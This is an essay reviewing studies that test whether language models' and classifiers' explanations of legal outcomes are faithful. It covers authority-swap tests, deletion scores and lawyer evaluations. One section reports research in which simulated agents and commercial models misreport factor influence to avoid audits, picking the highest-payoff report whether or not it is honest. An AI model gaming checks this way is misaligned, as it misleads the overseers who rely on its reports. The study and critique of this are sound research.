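normalised gain = (accuracy with explanations − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If observers predict 70% of the answers correctly without explanations and 79% with them, the gain is 0.09 / 0.30 = 0.30.

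Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, on questions about patients, employees, bank customers and moral dilemmas. In most of the datasets, the altered cases were real records that differed from the original in at most two features, which kept them realistic. Five language models, some of them among the 18, acted as observers. Every model's explanations helped the observers, with normalised gains of 11% to 37%.

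Most of that help did not depend on which model wrote the explanation. Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one written by a model from a different family that had given the same answer. The average gain, which ranged from 30% to 36% depending on the family, fell only to between 28% and 33%. They take the difference as evidence that models have information about themselves that other models lack. The difference was consistent across all five families, so they are probably right, but roughly nine tenths of the gain did not require that information. An explanation can apparently help an observer by describing how models usually treat such cases, much as an explanation that always cites amounts and injuries can look faithful in an editing test.

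The average also doesn't show how badly some explanations failed. In about 5% to 15% of cases, depending on the model, all five observers predicted wrongly after reading the explanation. In one dilemma, a car could stay on course and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. GPT-5.2 stayed on course and explained that it avoided active measures when the numbers were equal. But it swerved when the researchers swapped the men and women, even though the numbers were still equal.

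Explanations may help people less than they help language models. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) asked 28 volunteers to predict GPT-4's answers to altered yes/no questions. Explanations raised their accuracy from 61.4% to 63.4%, or about 15 more correct answers in 700, which could easily be due to chance. Their confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a scale from 1 to 5. A lawyer relying on such explanations could likewise become more confident without predicting the model much better.

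Some volunteers dropped a correct guess because of a detail in the explanation that didn't affect the model's answer. Others found that the explanation didn't address the condition that had changed. Explanations helped most when they stated a criterion that volunteers could apply directly to the new question. Hong and Roth also used two language models as observers, and the models' accuracy rose by about 15 and 31 percentage points on average. But on the questions that people had also answered, the observer models' predictions matched the human ones only about 60% of the time. Gains measured with model observers are therefore weak evidence that an explanation would help a lawyer.

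### Swapping the legal authority

A legal explanation usually names the rule behind the decision, and a tester can change that rule while leaving the facts alone. Sadhu, Arora and Seth (2026) did this in *Cited but Not Consulted* with seven open models of 8 to 70 billion parameters. They told each model to reason step by step, name the authority it relied on and give a verdict, and they usually ran 30 cases per condition. For a Strasbourg case, they might ask whether the state had violated Article 8, which protects private and family life, and then ask about Article 3, which prohibits torture and inhuman treatment. If the verdict stayed the same, it might not have depended on the article the model named.

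They adapted the method to three other datasets. For US Supreme Court opinions, they changed the subject area the model was asked about, for example from criminal procedure to economic activity. For confidentiality agreements, they asked about a different obligation. In CaseHOLD, as in Demir's test, a model reads an excerpt from a US judgment and picks what an earlier case decided. Here they kept the question and replaced the earlier case's name with "Doe v. Roe".

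The models named the right authority in 66.7% to 100% of their outputs. After the swap, the verdict changed in 30.0% to 76.7% of the Strasbourg and Supreme Court cases, 43.3% to 50.0% of the agreements and 0.0% to 21.7% of the CaseHOLD excerpts. The instructions required the models to name an authority and, outside CaseHOLD, the question supplied it, which makes the naming rate less impressive. Because the models name the authority nearly every time, naming it is almost no evidence of whether the verdict depends on it.

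The rates of change are harder to interpret, because an unchanged verdict can be correct. If prison staff read a man's medical letters, that may violate Article 8 but not Article 3, in which case the verdict should change. If the state violated both articles or neither, it should not. The correct answers for the two obligations differed in only 12 of the 30 confidentiality agreements, so a perfect model would have changed its verdict in 40% of them. The actual rates, 43.3% to 50.0%, were above 40%, though lower than the naming rate.

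In CaseHOLD, a perfect model might never change its answer, because the excerpt often contains enough to identify the right option, whatever the earlier case is called. Sadhu and colleagues acknowledge that their result can't distinguish a citation the model ignored from one it didn't need.

They therefore also tested cases where the correct answers differ, so a model that applies the authority correctly must change its verdict every time. The table shows how often, in percent, the verdict changed in Strasbourg cases, alongside two baselines.

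| Model | Question reworded | Empty authority | Article swapped, all cases | Article swapped, correct answers differ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 13.8 | 43.3 | 33.3 | 48.1 |
| Qwen3-14B | 13.8 | 51.7 | 31.0 | 51.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 23.3 | 46.4 | 58.6 | 53.3 |
| Llama-3-8B | 14.8 | 17.9 | 40.7 | 21.4 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 16.7 | 10.0 | 36.7 | 43.3 |

The last column is the study's best evidence. Where the verdict should always have changed, it changed at most about half the time. The corresponding rates were 33.3% to 66.7% for Supreme Court opinions and 50.0% to 66.7% for the agreements, though the second range is based on at most 12 documents per model.

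Legal errors probably explain some of this shortfall. A model that takes each article into account but gets one of the two answers wrong will also give the same verdict twice. If a model is right 80% of the time on each question and its errors are unrelated, its verdict will change in 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of these cases. Qwen3-8B was right in 88.9% of the original cases. If it did equally well on both articles, its verdict would be expected to change in about 80% of cases, but it changed in 48.1%. With about 30 cases, the margin of error is just under 20 points, so legal errors alone are unlikely to explain the gap. Llama-3-8B was right less than half the time, so poor performance on the task could by itself explain its low rate.

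Rewording the question while keeping its meaning changed 13.8% to 23.3% of the verdicts, which shows how unstable they are in general. For every model, swapping the article changed more verdicts than rewording did, so the article has some influence beyond the change of wording.

The empty authority is a placeholder with no legal standing. Sadhu and colleagues included it to test whether any change to the named authority would alter the verdict. For both Qwen models, the placeholder changed the verdict more often than a real article did, and the researchers call the overall pattern on Strasbourg cases mixed. But a state can't violate an article that doesn't exist, so "no violation" is a sensible answer whenever the question names the placeholder. Half of the original cases were violations, so a model that always gave that answer would change half of its verdicts if its original ones were right.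 By that reading, the Qwen models did well, and the worrying result is that Gemma changed only 10.0% of its verdicts when it had no real article to apply.

Sadhu and colleagues also used the models' internal states to estimate when each verdict settled. In the Strasbourg cases, the verdict never settled before the model had named the article, but this means little because models name the article at the very start. After the verdict had settled, the six smaller models named the article again in only 20% to 70% of cases. But a model can use an article without repeating its name, and the researchers don't treat this as causal evidence.

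Neither larger size nor legal training solved the problem. The model with 70 billion parameters changed its verdict in 40.0% of Strasbourg cases, which is within the range of the smaller models. A model trained for legal reasoning, which the researchers had to reconstruct from partial files, did so in 33.3%. Most differences between individual models are too small to trust because each model was tested on only 30 cases.

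Nobody appears to have run any of these tests on a current frontier model with court cases. The frontier models in the other studies answered questions about medicine, business, ethics or general knowledge. Chen and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 edited criminal cases but scored its legal answers, not its explanations. *Know Your Limits*, a 2026 study of five language models on confidentiality agreements, concerns whether a conclusion follows formally from the text, not whether the model's answer depended on that text. Sadhu and colleagues also mention *FACET*, a working paper in which Jambula alters the facts of US injury claims and checks whether the factors a model reports change too. Moderately typical factors did change, but the most typical ones did not.

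### Choosing which reported facts to check

Each check takes several runs of the model, so a tester with a limited budget might check only the facts that the explanation cites. This finds false citations but not omissions. *How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows that this approach can also reward a model for leaving facts out.

In their setup, a model gives each fact a number from 0 to 1 for its influence. The tester checks some of the facts by altering each one n times and counting how often the answer changes. The model's penalty for a checked fact is the squared difference between its number and the observed share. If p is the reported influence and d is the true one, the expected penalty is

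(p − d)² + d(1 − d) / n.

The last term is noise from using only a few alterations, and it adds a penalty even when the report is honest. Suppose altering a fact changes the answer half the time, and the tester alters it three times. An honest report of 0.5 then gets an average penalty of 0.25 / 3 = 0.083 whenever the tester checks that fact. If the tester checks facts in proportion to their reported influence, a report of 0 means no check and no penalty. If the tester checks the fact regardless of the report, a report of 0 gets an average penalty of 0.25 + 0.083 = 0.333, which is higher than the penalty for the honest report.

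Zhang and colleagues simulated an agent that always chose the report with the best expected score. When the reports determined which facts were checked, the agent set 36.9% of the factors to zero. Choosing 10% of the checks without regard to the report restored honest reporting to about 98%.

They then offered five commercial models from the Qwen and DeepSeek families a choice of reports. None of the data was about law. When given the expected payoff of each report, the models nearly always picked the one with the highest payoff, honest or not. When given only a description of the checking rule, they adapted much less. A tester who examines a finished model therefore has little reason to fear that it is gaming the checks. The risk is greater for a developer who uses the results as a training reward, because training could teach the model to omit facts even if it never infers the rule.

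A reserve of 10% may be enough to remove the incentive, but it is too small to estimate how often explanations leave out a decisive fact. With 50 checks, it covers five facts, and most facts in a case file have no effect on the prediction. A tester would have to use a much larger share of the checks on facts that the explanations don't mention.

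## Comparing removal effects with the sentences lawyers mark

The tests described so far start with an explanation and check it against the model. In another group of studies, lawyers first mark the text that matters to the outcome, and researchers then measure how closely the model's reliance on the text matches those marks. This measures agreement between the model and the lawyers, but it measures an explanation's faithfulness only indirectly. A poor match could mean that the model relies on different text from the lawyers, or that the method used to estimate its reliance is wrong.

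An attribution method can also match the lawyers' marks without showing what the model relied on. In the detention case, the method and the lawyers might both pick sentences A and B even if the model relied on the name "Dorva". Deleting A and B would reveal this, because it measures the change in the model's own confidence. So it matters whether a study removed text or only compared attribution scores with the lawyers' marks.

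### Swiss appeals with text marked for and against

The 2024 Swiss study by Santosh and colleagues removed text to test BERT-type classifiers, which are now old. Its data are still unusually informative because the lawyers marked text on both sides of each case. The marks come from a project that *From Occlusion to Transparency* (Baumgartner, 2022) describes as an evaluation of plausibility. Baumgartner chose deletion partly because earlier work had found that its output resembled human annotations. That is a risky reason, since a method chosen this way may overstate how closely a model resembles a lawyer.

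The sample contained 108 appeals from 2015 to 2020, split almost evenly between German, French and Italian. The researchers aimed for equal numbers of approvals and dismissals. A lawyer and two law students spent five months marking passages as supporting the court's judgment, opposing it or neutral.

The German cases were the only ones that all three annotators marked, so the agreement figures cover only German. In the first round, 64% to 82% of the text marked by either member of a pair was marked by both. These figures include marks on the lower court's name, which is easy to find. The annotators agreed less about opposing text and settled their differences in discussion.

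The deletion test used the 74 appeals from 2017 onwards because the earlier ones came from data used to tune the models. The page for the resulting dataset, *OcclusionSwissJudgmentPrediction*, lists the 74 unaltered texts and 28,331 versions with one to four passages of the same label deleted.

Santosh and colleagues tested six kinds of classifier. For the first two, they trained a separate classifier for each language, using a BERT model for that language in one and a multilingual model in the other. For the next two, they added machine-translated cases to this training. For the last two, they trained one multilingual model on all three languages together, with and without translations.

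If deleting text lowered a classifier's confidence, the researchers labelled that text supporting, and if confidence rose, they labelled it opposing. They compared these labels with the lawyers' using F1, which combines precision (how many of the passages given a label deserved it) and recall (how many of the passages that deserved the label received it):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

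For supporting text, F1 ranged from 15 to 27 out of 100 in German, 40 to 49 in French and 11 to 20 in Italian. For opposing text it stayed below 4 in every language. The same classifiers scored 65 to 72 when predicting outcomes.

Models that predicted outcomes better did not reliably match the lawyers' choices of supporting text better. The multilingual model predicted outcomes worse than the single-language models in all three languages, but matched the lawyers' choices better. Adding translations to the joint model raised its prediction score in German from 68.7 to 70.6, but lowered its agreement score on supporting text from 27.0 to 22.0. Santosh and colleagues conclude that the models don't align well with legal experts.

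### How good the Swiss scores could have been

That conclusion may be right, but the scores are weak evidence for it. The labels depend only on the sign of the change, so almost no passage can count as neutral. Yet neutral deletions made up 89% of the German total, 60% of the French and 97% of the Italian. Labelling everything neutral would have given F1 scores of 94, 75 and 99 for that class. The classifiers scored 12 to 19 in German and 4 to 6 in the other languages, so at most about one in ten neutral deletions received the right label.

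The other neutral deletions were placed in the supporting and opposing classes, where they lowered precision. Because the classes are so unequal, the scores should be compared with baselines, and the study gives enough counts to calculate some.

| F1 score | Supporting: German | French | Italian | Opposing: German | French | Italian |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The six classifiers | 15–27 | 40–49 | 11–20 | 2.0–3.8 | 1.4–2.0 | 0.5–1.0 |
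| Coin toss between supporting and opposing | 17 | 44 | 4 | 3.1 | 2.0 | 1.3 |
| Same label for every deletion | 18 | 56 | 4 | 3.1 | 2.0 | 1.3 |
| Right on all marked text, neutral text split evenly | 31 | 72 | 8 | 6.7 | 6.3 | 2.7 |

The French scores are the highest but the least impressive. Labelling every deletion as "supporting" would have scored 56, more than any of the six classifiers, and three of them scored lower than a coin toss would. In Italian, a method that ignored the text could score at most about 4, so scores of 11 to 20 show some real agreement with the lawyers.

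The last row describes a model that reacts to every supporting and opposing passage as the lawyers would, and whose confidence rises as often as it falls when neutral text is deleted. This model would score only 3 to 7 on opposing text, so a score below 4 is much less bad than it sounds. However, the classifiers did no better than chance in French and Italian, and hardly better in German.

The Italian classifiers beat the last row on supporting text. This is possible only if most deletions of neutral text raised their confidence, so that those deletions were classed as opposing rather than supporting. That would also explain why they scored below a coin toss on opposing text. A classifier that generally becomes more confident when text is removed can therefore score better on supporting text and worse on opposing text without treating the marked passages any differently.

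A few cases also have a large influence on the scores. The French counts include 659 deletions of three supporting passages and 1,477 deletions of four, which is possible only if at least one case had 12 or more supporting passages. Choosing one to four passages out of 12 gives 12 + 66 + 220 + 495 = 793 combinations, so one of the 24 French cases supplied at least 793 of the 2,467 French deletions of supporting text, or almost a third.

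Another mismatch is that the lawyers marked text as supporting or opposing the court's judgment, whereas Santosh and colleagues define their score relative to the model's prediction. Suppose the court approved an appeal because the lower court had refused to hear a witness, and the model wrongly predicts dismissal with 0.60 confidence. Deleting the sentence about the witness raises that confidence to 0.66. The signed change is −0.06, so the sentence counts as opposing, while the lawyers marked it as supporting. The labels conflict even though the sentence favours approval both in the lawyers' reading and in its effect on the model.

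In such a case, a model that understood every passage but misjudged the balance between them would get every label backwards. The reported F1 scores cover all the deletions, so they include the cases that the model got wrong. (It isn't entirely clear which probability the researchers used, because when they swapped the names of lower courts, they interpreted the same score as a change in the probability of approval.)

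A tester could fix the mismatch by always measuring confidence in the outcome that the court reached. In the example, removing the sentence lowers the model's confidence in approval from 0.40 to 0.34, so the sentence correctly counts as supporting. Reporting results separately for correct and incorrect predictions would also help.

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is a better measure for the unequal classes. It is the probability that a randomly chosen marked passage scores higher than a randomly chosen unmarked one. Random scoring would give about 0.5 however few passages the lawyers marked, and AUROC requires no cutoff for how small a change counts as neutral. Each case should also count equally, however many combinations of passages it yields.

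AUROC would not solve the repetition problem, because A and B would still both rank low when deleted one at a time. Deleting several passages with the same label together, as the Swiss study did, can reveal the combined effect of such pairs.

### Indian appeals and five sets of marks

An earlier comparison used the Indian Legal Documents Corpus, a 2021 collection of about 35,000 Supreme Court cases. Its creators gave 56 cases to five legal experts, a law professor and students, who each predicted the outcome and marked the sentences that explained their prediction. The experts' accuracy ranged from 89% to 98%, while the best model's accuracy on the full test set was 78%. *Vichara* (2026), a system that predicts and explains the outcomes of Indian appeals, still uses the 56 cases as a benchmark.

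The creators removed the court's final decision from these texts but left the rest of the judgment, including much of the court's reasoning as well as the case facts. The model therefore received reasoning that the Swiss classifiers did not. The parts that most affected its prediction were usually near the end of the document.

The 2021 study removed text in two stages. The researchers split each document into chunks of 512 tokens, masked the model's internal summary of one chunk at a time, and measured how much the model's confidence fell. In each chunk that had supported the prediction, they then masked one sentence at a time, divided the effect by the sentence's length, and selected about 40% of the sentences. Chunks overlapped by 100 tokens, so text near the edge of a masked chunk could still reach the model through the neighbouring chunk.

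The selected sentences matched the experts' marks only moderately. Text that was both selected and marked made up 32% to 33% of all the text that was selected or marked, depending on the expert. It made up 59% to 83% of the smaller of the two sets.

The second measure can make almost any selection look good. For the expert with the 83% figure, the shared text made up only 35% of the larger selection, so one selection was more than twice as long as the other. If an expert marks most of a document, even random sentences will mostly fall within the marks. Neither measure is much use unless the tester also knows how well a random selection of the same length would score.

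*Pre-trained Language Models for the Legal Domain* (Paul, Mandal and colleagues, 2022) used the same 56 cases but removed no text. It measured the statistical distance between the distribution of a model's attention across the chunks of a case and the distribution of an expert's marks, with lower values meaning a closer match. Further training on Indian legal documents reduced one model's average distance from 50.9 to 41.6, while its F1 for predicting outcomes rose only from 82.4 to 82.8. The model with the best F1, 83.1, had a slightly larger distance of 43.6.

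As in the Swiss results, better prediction didn't reliably bring better agreement with experts. But attention weights describe how a model combines its inputs, and a chunk with a high weight may have little effect on the outcome. Without deleting the chunks, nobody can tell whether the model that moved closer to the experts also depends more on the text they marked.

### Rule of Thumb on cases predicted correctly

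*Legal Judgment Reimagined* (2024) introduced PredEx, a collection of Indian cases with a larger set of marks. *Rule of Thumb* (Rawal, Onitiu and colleagues, 2026) used PredEx, rather than the 56 cases with five sets of marks, to compare attribution methods on a classifier of appeal outcomes.

Their own method, also called Rule of Thumb, trains a small additional model to reproduce the classifier's existing predictions from random parts of the texts, so it needs no new predictions from the classifier. A word scores highly if including it makes the small model more accurate. The researchers compared this method with SHAP and LIME, which run the classifier on many altered texts, and with Integrated Gradients, which uses the classifier's internal calculations. The study compared the attribution scores from all four methods with the marks, but didn't delete the marked passages to see how the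 classifier's predictions changed.

Rawal and colleagues noticed the mismatch that affects the Swiss scores. Because the annotators explained the court's outcome while the attribution methods explain the model's prediction, they dropped every case the model predicted wrongly. They also dropped cases with very short highlights or marks they couldn't match to the text. Of the 502 remaining cases, they explained 101 and used the other 401 to train Rule of Thumb.

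| Method | Average AUROC, weighted by passage length |
|---|---|
| Rule of Thumb | 0.77 |
| SHAP | 0.74 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.65 |
| LIME | 0.62 |
| Random scores | 0.47 |

Random scores should average 0.50, so a deviation of 0.03 can apparently arise by chance. The gap between Rule of Thumb and SHAP is the same size, so their order is uncertain. The evidence that both outperform LIME is stronger.

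Even that advantage doesn't show which method is more faithful. Rawal and colleagues note that their quality measure reflects only agreement with law students, "not necessarily" better explanations. Their method's faithfulness is especially hard to judge because it rewards words that predict the classifier's output, whether or not the classifier uses them. If cases from Dorva usually mention long detention, the phrase "long detention" could help predict the output of a classifier that relies only on the town's name.

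The texts also make agreement easier. In an appeal about tax deductions, for example, the classifier's input includes the court's statement that the amount claimed is not deductible. A law student will mark such a sentence, and almost any useful attribution method should find it. A method with a high AUROC on these judgments may therefore still miss the decisive sentences in a statement of facts.

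Dropping wrong predictions removes the mismatch, but it also removes the cases where a lawyer would most want to know what caused the error. Even the correct predictions may be based on something other than the lawyers' reasons.

### Paragraphs the Strasbourg court cited

The results were much worse for Strasbourg cases, where the model read only the facts. Staliūnaitė, Valvoda and Satoh (2024), in *Comparative Study of Explainability Methods for Legal Outcome Prediction*, trained a classifier to label each Convention article as violated, claimed but not violated, or not claimed. They used the paragraphs that the Court cited in its judgment, which a program had identified by matching references, instead of asking lawyers to mark the facts.

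The researchers tested two explanation methods. Integrated Gradients starts from a blank input, moves step by step towards the real text, and adds up how strongly each word affects the output along the way, without removing any passages. The other method removes text by masking one paragraph at a time and measures how this affects the model's choice between two labels. The researchers adapted it to whole paragraphs because masking every word separately would have taken too much computation.

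Neither method's scores matched the cited paragraphs well. The correlations had absolute values between 0.003 and 0.094, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. The largest, for articles claimed but not violated, was not statistically significant. Repeating the experiments with a model that accepts longer texts suggested that BERT's 512-token limit was not the cause of the weak correlations.

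These correlations are hard to compare with the Indian AUROC scores, but a rough conversion is possible. If the Court cites a share s of the paragraphs, the rank correlation is approximately

correlation = √(3s(1 − s)) × (2 × AUROC − 1).

When 30% of the paragraphs are cited, a correlation of 0.094 corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.56, and an AUROC of 0.77 would correspond to a correlation of about 0.43. So the studies' results differ even when converted to the same measure. The difference could come from the texts, the marks or the models, which also differ between the studies.

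Some of the low correlations were predictable. When the model predicts that nobody claimed an article, the paragraphs the Court cited concern other articles, so there is no reason to expect them to explain that prediction. The model also correctly classified only 87 of the 842 instances where an article was claimed but not violated. For the other 755, the researchers compared the reasons for a wrong prediction with citations from a judgment that reached a different result, much as in the Swiss study.

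Staliūnaitė and colleagues also tried removing legal concepts from the model's internal representation of a case, without changing the text. The largest fall in F1 was 0.26 (on a scale from 0 to 1), which was not statistically significant. They take this as evidence that the model doesn't need the concepts. But the annotated test sets were small, and a fall of that size would matter if it were real, so the experiment can't rule out that the model needs some of them.

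Another limit of the marks is that a list of cited paragraphs can show that a fact is relevant, but not which side it helps. In one case the researchers read, a dispute over contact with a child, the model correctly predicted that the state had not violated the right to a fair trial. The masking method gave its top rank to a paragraph in which a court dismissed the father's request because he had not submitted the required documents. The Court had cited this paragraph, and it supports the prediction. The second-ranked paragraph reported that the mother had refused to cooperate with supervised meetings, which the researchers read as favouring the father's claim. The Swiss labels do record which side a fact helps, although the study's scoring obscured much of this information.

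## How a lawyer judged explanations that scored well

If a lawyer marks the facts that support a case's outcome in advance, a different selection might support it equally well. Researchers can instead ask a lawyer whether a finished explanation is convincing and compare the answer with the explanation's removal scores. Luo and colleagues (2022) planned an early comparison of this kind in Canada, in *Evaluating Explanation Correctness in Legal Decision Making*. They aimed to compute faithfulness and to measure plausibility through user studies with lawyers, across several legal tasks, because earlier evaluations lacked thorough expert feedback. Namazov and colleagues have since made such a comparison for Strasbourg cases, using two newer methods of extracting passages.

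### Correcting the data

Namazov and colleagues first had to rebuild the dataset. The 2019 collection by Chalkidis and colleagues lists 5,263 cases as non-violations, but they found that only 1,143 of these (22%) really were. About 3,800 of the others were wholly or partly inadmissible. In some of the rest, the Court had found a violation but worded its conclusion in a way that the original keyword search missed. An earlier classifier had learned to react to the word "represented" because of wrong labels like these.

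The researchers downloaded about 390,000 cases from HUDOC, the Court's database, and kept 89,000 English documents with usable metadata. A legal expert then helped them write filters for the Court's conclusions. For example, an award of damages counts as a sign of a violation. They dropped cases that the Court had struck out or found inadmissible, and cases where it had found the same article both violated and not violated. This left 15,221 violations but only 1,573 non-violations, so they selected 1,573 of the violations to match, preserving the mix of articles and years.

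Their classifier was LEGAL-BERT, a version of BERT trained on legal texts. Cases in the balanced dataset average 4,300 tokens, more than eight times what the model accepts at once, so it processed all the facts of each case in chunks and combined them before predicting. Its F1 score was 0.77 out of 1, compared with about 0.50 for random guessing. It did better on Article 8 (0.83) than on Article 6, the right to a fair trial (0.76).

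### How MaRC and ISR choose passages

MaRC (masked rationale creation) treats the choice of passages as an optimisation problem. It gives every token a mask value between 0 and 1. At 1 the token stays as it is, at 0 a meaningless padding token takes its place, and in between the classifier receives a blend of the two. MaRC then adjusts the mask values repeatedly to make this sum as small as possible:

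−log p(kept text) + log p(rest of the text) + length penalty + fragmentation penalty

Here p is the classifier's confidence in the label it predicted from the full case. The first term is small when p is high on the kept text alone, and the second is small when p is low on the rest of the text. The length penalty grows with the square of the average mask value, which discourages keeping a lot of text. To avoid isolated words, each token also passes some of its weight to its neighbours, and the last penalty favours spreading that weight widely.

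The original MaRC looked for text that supported the correct label. Namazov and colleagues changed it to explain the predicted label, because someone using the classifier on a new case doesn't know the correct one.

ISR (instance-specific rationale extraction) combines existing attribution methods and picks whichever works best for the case at hand:

1. Score every token with seven methods, including LIME and attention weights.
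2. For each method, slide a window along the text and add up the scores inside it. Repeat this for each window length, from five tokens to 2.5% of the case.
3. Merge overlapping windows, and keep the passages that score above the average for their length.
4. Mask the passages from each combination of method and length in turn, and run the classifier again.
5. Use the combination that changes the classifier's output most.

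One of the seven methods assigns scores at random, so ISR can present randomly chosen passages as the explanation if masking them happens to affect the classifier more than masking any others.

### What the scores reward

The table gives the normalised confidence scores and F1 scores that Namazov and colleagues calculated for ISR, MaRC, random choice and three of the methods that ISR draws on. A good method has a high F1 on the passages alone and a low F1 when they are masked.

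| Method | Normalised sufficiency | Normalised comprehensiveness | F1, passages alone | F1, passages masked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 0.25 | 0.45 | 0.51 | 0.54 |
| Attention weights | 0.26 | 0.42 | 0.73 | 0.44 |
| Scaled attention | 0.31 | 0.53 | 0.57 | 0.54 |
| LIME | 0.31 | 0.46 | 0.56 | 0.41 |
| ISR | 0.28 | 0.62 | 0.60 | 0.52 |
| MaRC | 0.61 | 0.78 | 0.58 | 0.44 |

MaRC has the best confidence scores by a wide margin. ISR comes second on comprehensiveness but hardly beats random choice on sufficiency. These results are largely expected from how the two methods work. MaRC minimises a sum whose first two terms depend on the same two confidences as sufficiency and comprehensiveness, for the same classifier and the same case. ISR looks for passages whose removal changes the output, which is close to maximising comprehensiveness, but its search does not reward sufficiency.

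MaRC's lead therefore comes partly from its design. The result still shows that a small part of a case can produce most of the classifier's confidence, which was not guaranteed. Across the 334 test cases, MaRC picked an average of 29 passages per case, each about 18 tokens long, or roughly an eighth of the text. ISR picked slightly more text in total, so length doesn't explain why MaRC scored higher. But MaRC finds its passages by searching for a high score, so it may be exploiting the classifier's odd reactions to unnatural inputs, like the random search that Hase and colleagues tested.

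The methods rank differently by F1. When the classifier saw only MaRC's passages, F1 fell from 0.77 to 0.58, so the predicted label must have changed in many cases. With only the passages that had the highest attention weights, F1 was still 0.73, although confidence fell nearly as much as with random passages. This can happen because a large loss of confidence doesn't always change the label. A good average like MaRC's can also hide a minority of cases where the passages fail completely.

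Masking random passages lowered F1 from 0.77 to 0.54, which is close to guessing. This classifier evidently performs badly when text is missing, regardless of its content, and that inflates every comprehensiveness score in the table.

Namazov and colleagues also ran ROAR, retraining the classifier after masking the highest-scoring tokens in every case. They masked the same share of tokens for each method, so no method could gain by choosing longer passages. ROAR ranked the methods differently from the confidence scores, but the two results are compatible because ROAR tests retrained classifiers instead of the original. A weakness of this check is that it masked the tokens with the highest positive scores first, so tokens that a method had marked as opposing the prediction stayed in the text until late. The researchers suspect that this helps explain why performance held up for some methods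 even with most of the text masked.

### Thirty documents for Expert B

For the legal evaluation, Namazov and colleagues used ten cases in which the Court had found a violation, five under Article 6 and five under Article 8. A lawyer, Expert A, read the facts of each case without the Court's reasoning. Expert A knew which article the Court had found to be violated and marked the text that supported this outcome. MaRC and ISR extracted passages from the same cases.

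A second lawyer, Expert B, then received 30 documents, one for each case from each of the three sources. Each document contained only the selected passages, joined together. Expert B, who had not seen the cases before, judged whether the passages together supported the existence of a violation and whether they were sufficient, meaning they contained more or less everything needed to infer one. In the detention case, "The regional court later acknowledged the delay" would support a violation but would not be sufficient, because it doesn't give the length or cause of the delay.

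Nine of the ten ISR documents and seven of the ten MaRC documents failed on both questions. The researchers give no count for Expert A's selections, which are the control, and report only that these were "far more sufficient". If Expert B had also rejected three or four of them, MaRC's seven failures would be weaker evidence against it.

For ISR, the lawyer's verdict on sufficiency largely agrees with the score, since a normalised sufficiency of 0.28 means that the classifier also lost most of its confidence when given only ISR's passages. The verdict and the score conflict for MaRC, whose passages restored much of the classifier's confidence but rarely persuaded a lawyer. Expert B preferred MaRC to ISR, which matches their order by score. But only three documents passed at least one question with MaRC, compared with one for ISR, and chance alone would produce such a difference more than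 half the time.

### Wrong facts or broken sentences

Expert B mainly objected that the passages were hard to understand. One fragment reads "stated that, based" and another "non-enforcement (section 74)". Others are stray dates or lists of numbers. Expert B wrote that the ISR passages from *Malayevy v. Russia*, a case about the ownership of a flat and an eviction, "do not make any sense at all".

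Some of the fragments did come from relevant parts of the facts. In *Bul'ková v. Slovakia*, a lawsuit over a flat began in 1999 and was repeatedly adjourned. ISR selected the sentence in which Slovakia's Constitutional Court ruled on the applicant's right to a hearing, but cut it off before the ruling itself. Another fragment contains the words "within a reasonable time". The Constitutional Court's sentence may matter as much as the regional court's acknowledgement in the detention case, but the fragments don't show whether the Constitutional Court had found a breach. MaRC selected several passages about hearings postponed because the defendant hadn't appeared, which are also relevant to the delay.

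The same thing happened in *Vassallo v. Hungary*, where a father sought the return of his children from Hungary to Spain. Both methods picked the opening statement that the case concerned the authorities' alleged failure to deal with his application swiftly. MaRC also included the Constitutional Court's suspension of the orders to return the children. But between these passages there are fragments such as "ibiza alone . b . went to hungary", which make sense only to someone who knows the story. Expert A selected passages that cover the events in order, from the parents' marriage to the court orders.

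Namazov and colleagues conclude that the model's reasons differ substantially from those of legal experts, but a lawyer's verdicts alone can't establish this. A lawyer might reject a set of passages because the classifier relied on the wrong facts, or because the extraction method cut the right facts into pieces. If a passage is unreadable, its rejection doesn't show which of these happened.

Their guidelines included two more questions that could have helped separate the two. One asked whether each passage supported a violation, with the surrounding text available. It had separate answers for irrelevant passages and for those that were incomplete or pointed both ways. The other asked the lawyer to read the whole decision and then say whether the passages were sufficient. The researchers left both questions out of the final evaluation because they had not found them informative enough.

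A more direct test would extend every fragment to a full sentence and show the result to the lawyer. Because the new passages would be longer, the tester would also have to recompute the removal scores and compare them with the scores for random whole sentences. Namazov and colleagues did not test whole sentences, so we don't know whether a method that selects them can both score well on removal and satisfy the lawyer.

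More text alone would probably not help, since Expert A selected fewer tokens across the ten cases (3,959) than MaRC did (5,183). Expert A chose 91 passages averaging about 44 tokens, while MaRC chose 168 averaging about 31. Expert A's passages were usually whole paragraphs or long uninterrupted parts of them, and they preserved the order of events. That order is especially important under Article 6, where complaints are often about the length and course of the proceedings.

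The formatting may also have influenced Expert B. In the sample documents, the passages from MaRC and ISR are in lower case, with spaces around the punctuation and a marker for unknown characters where the quotation marks should be, while Expert A's passages look like ordinary text. Expert B could therefore have told which documents came from a machine, and may have judged them more harshly. Seeing every case three times may have had the opposite effect, because the fragments would be easier to follow for anyone who had already read A's version.

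### Ten violations and one judge

Seven failures in ten cases are consistent with a true failure rate between about 35% and 93%. Namazov and colleagues explain that they could not use a larger sample because the expert work cost thousands of euros. The removal scores are averages over 334 cases, while the verdicts cover only ten. Some of the seven MaRC documents that Expert B rejected may have had poor removal scores themselves, in which case the lawyer and the classifier agreed about them. Listing each document's scores beside its verdict would show whether this happened.

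Because all ten cases ended in a violation, the experiment doesn't show how lawyers would judge explanations of "no violation". These could be harder to write and assess. A finding of no violation often depends on something that did not happen, such as a long delay, so there may be no sentence to highlight.

It is also unclear whether another lawyer would have reached the same verdicts as Expert B. Four legal experts wrote the guidelines together, labelling twelve pilot decisions over four rounds and discussing their disagreements after each round. During this training, they judged whether individual passages supported a violation. Their agreement, measured by a coefficient called alpha (where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect), was a respectable 0.73 for MaRC's passages but a low 0.53 for ISR's, so even trained lawyers often disagreed about whether an ISR passage supported a violation. Expert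 B, working alone, judged complete sets of passages, and neither figure measures how well two lawyers would agree about those.

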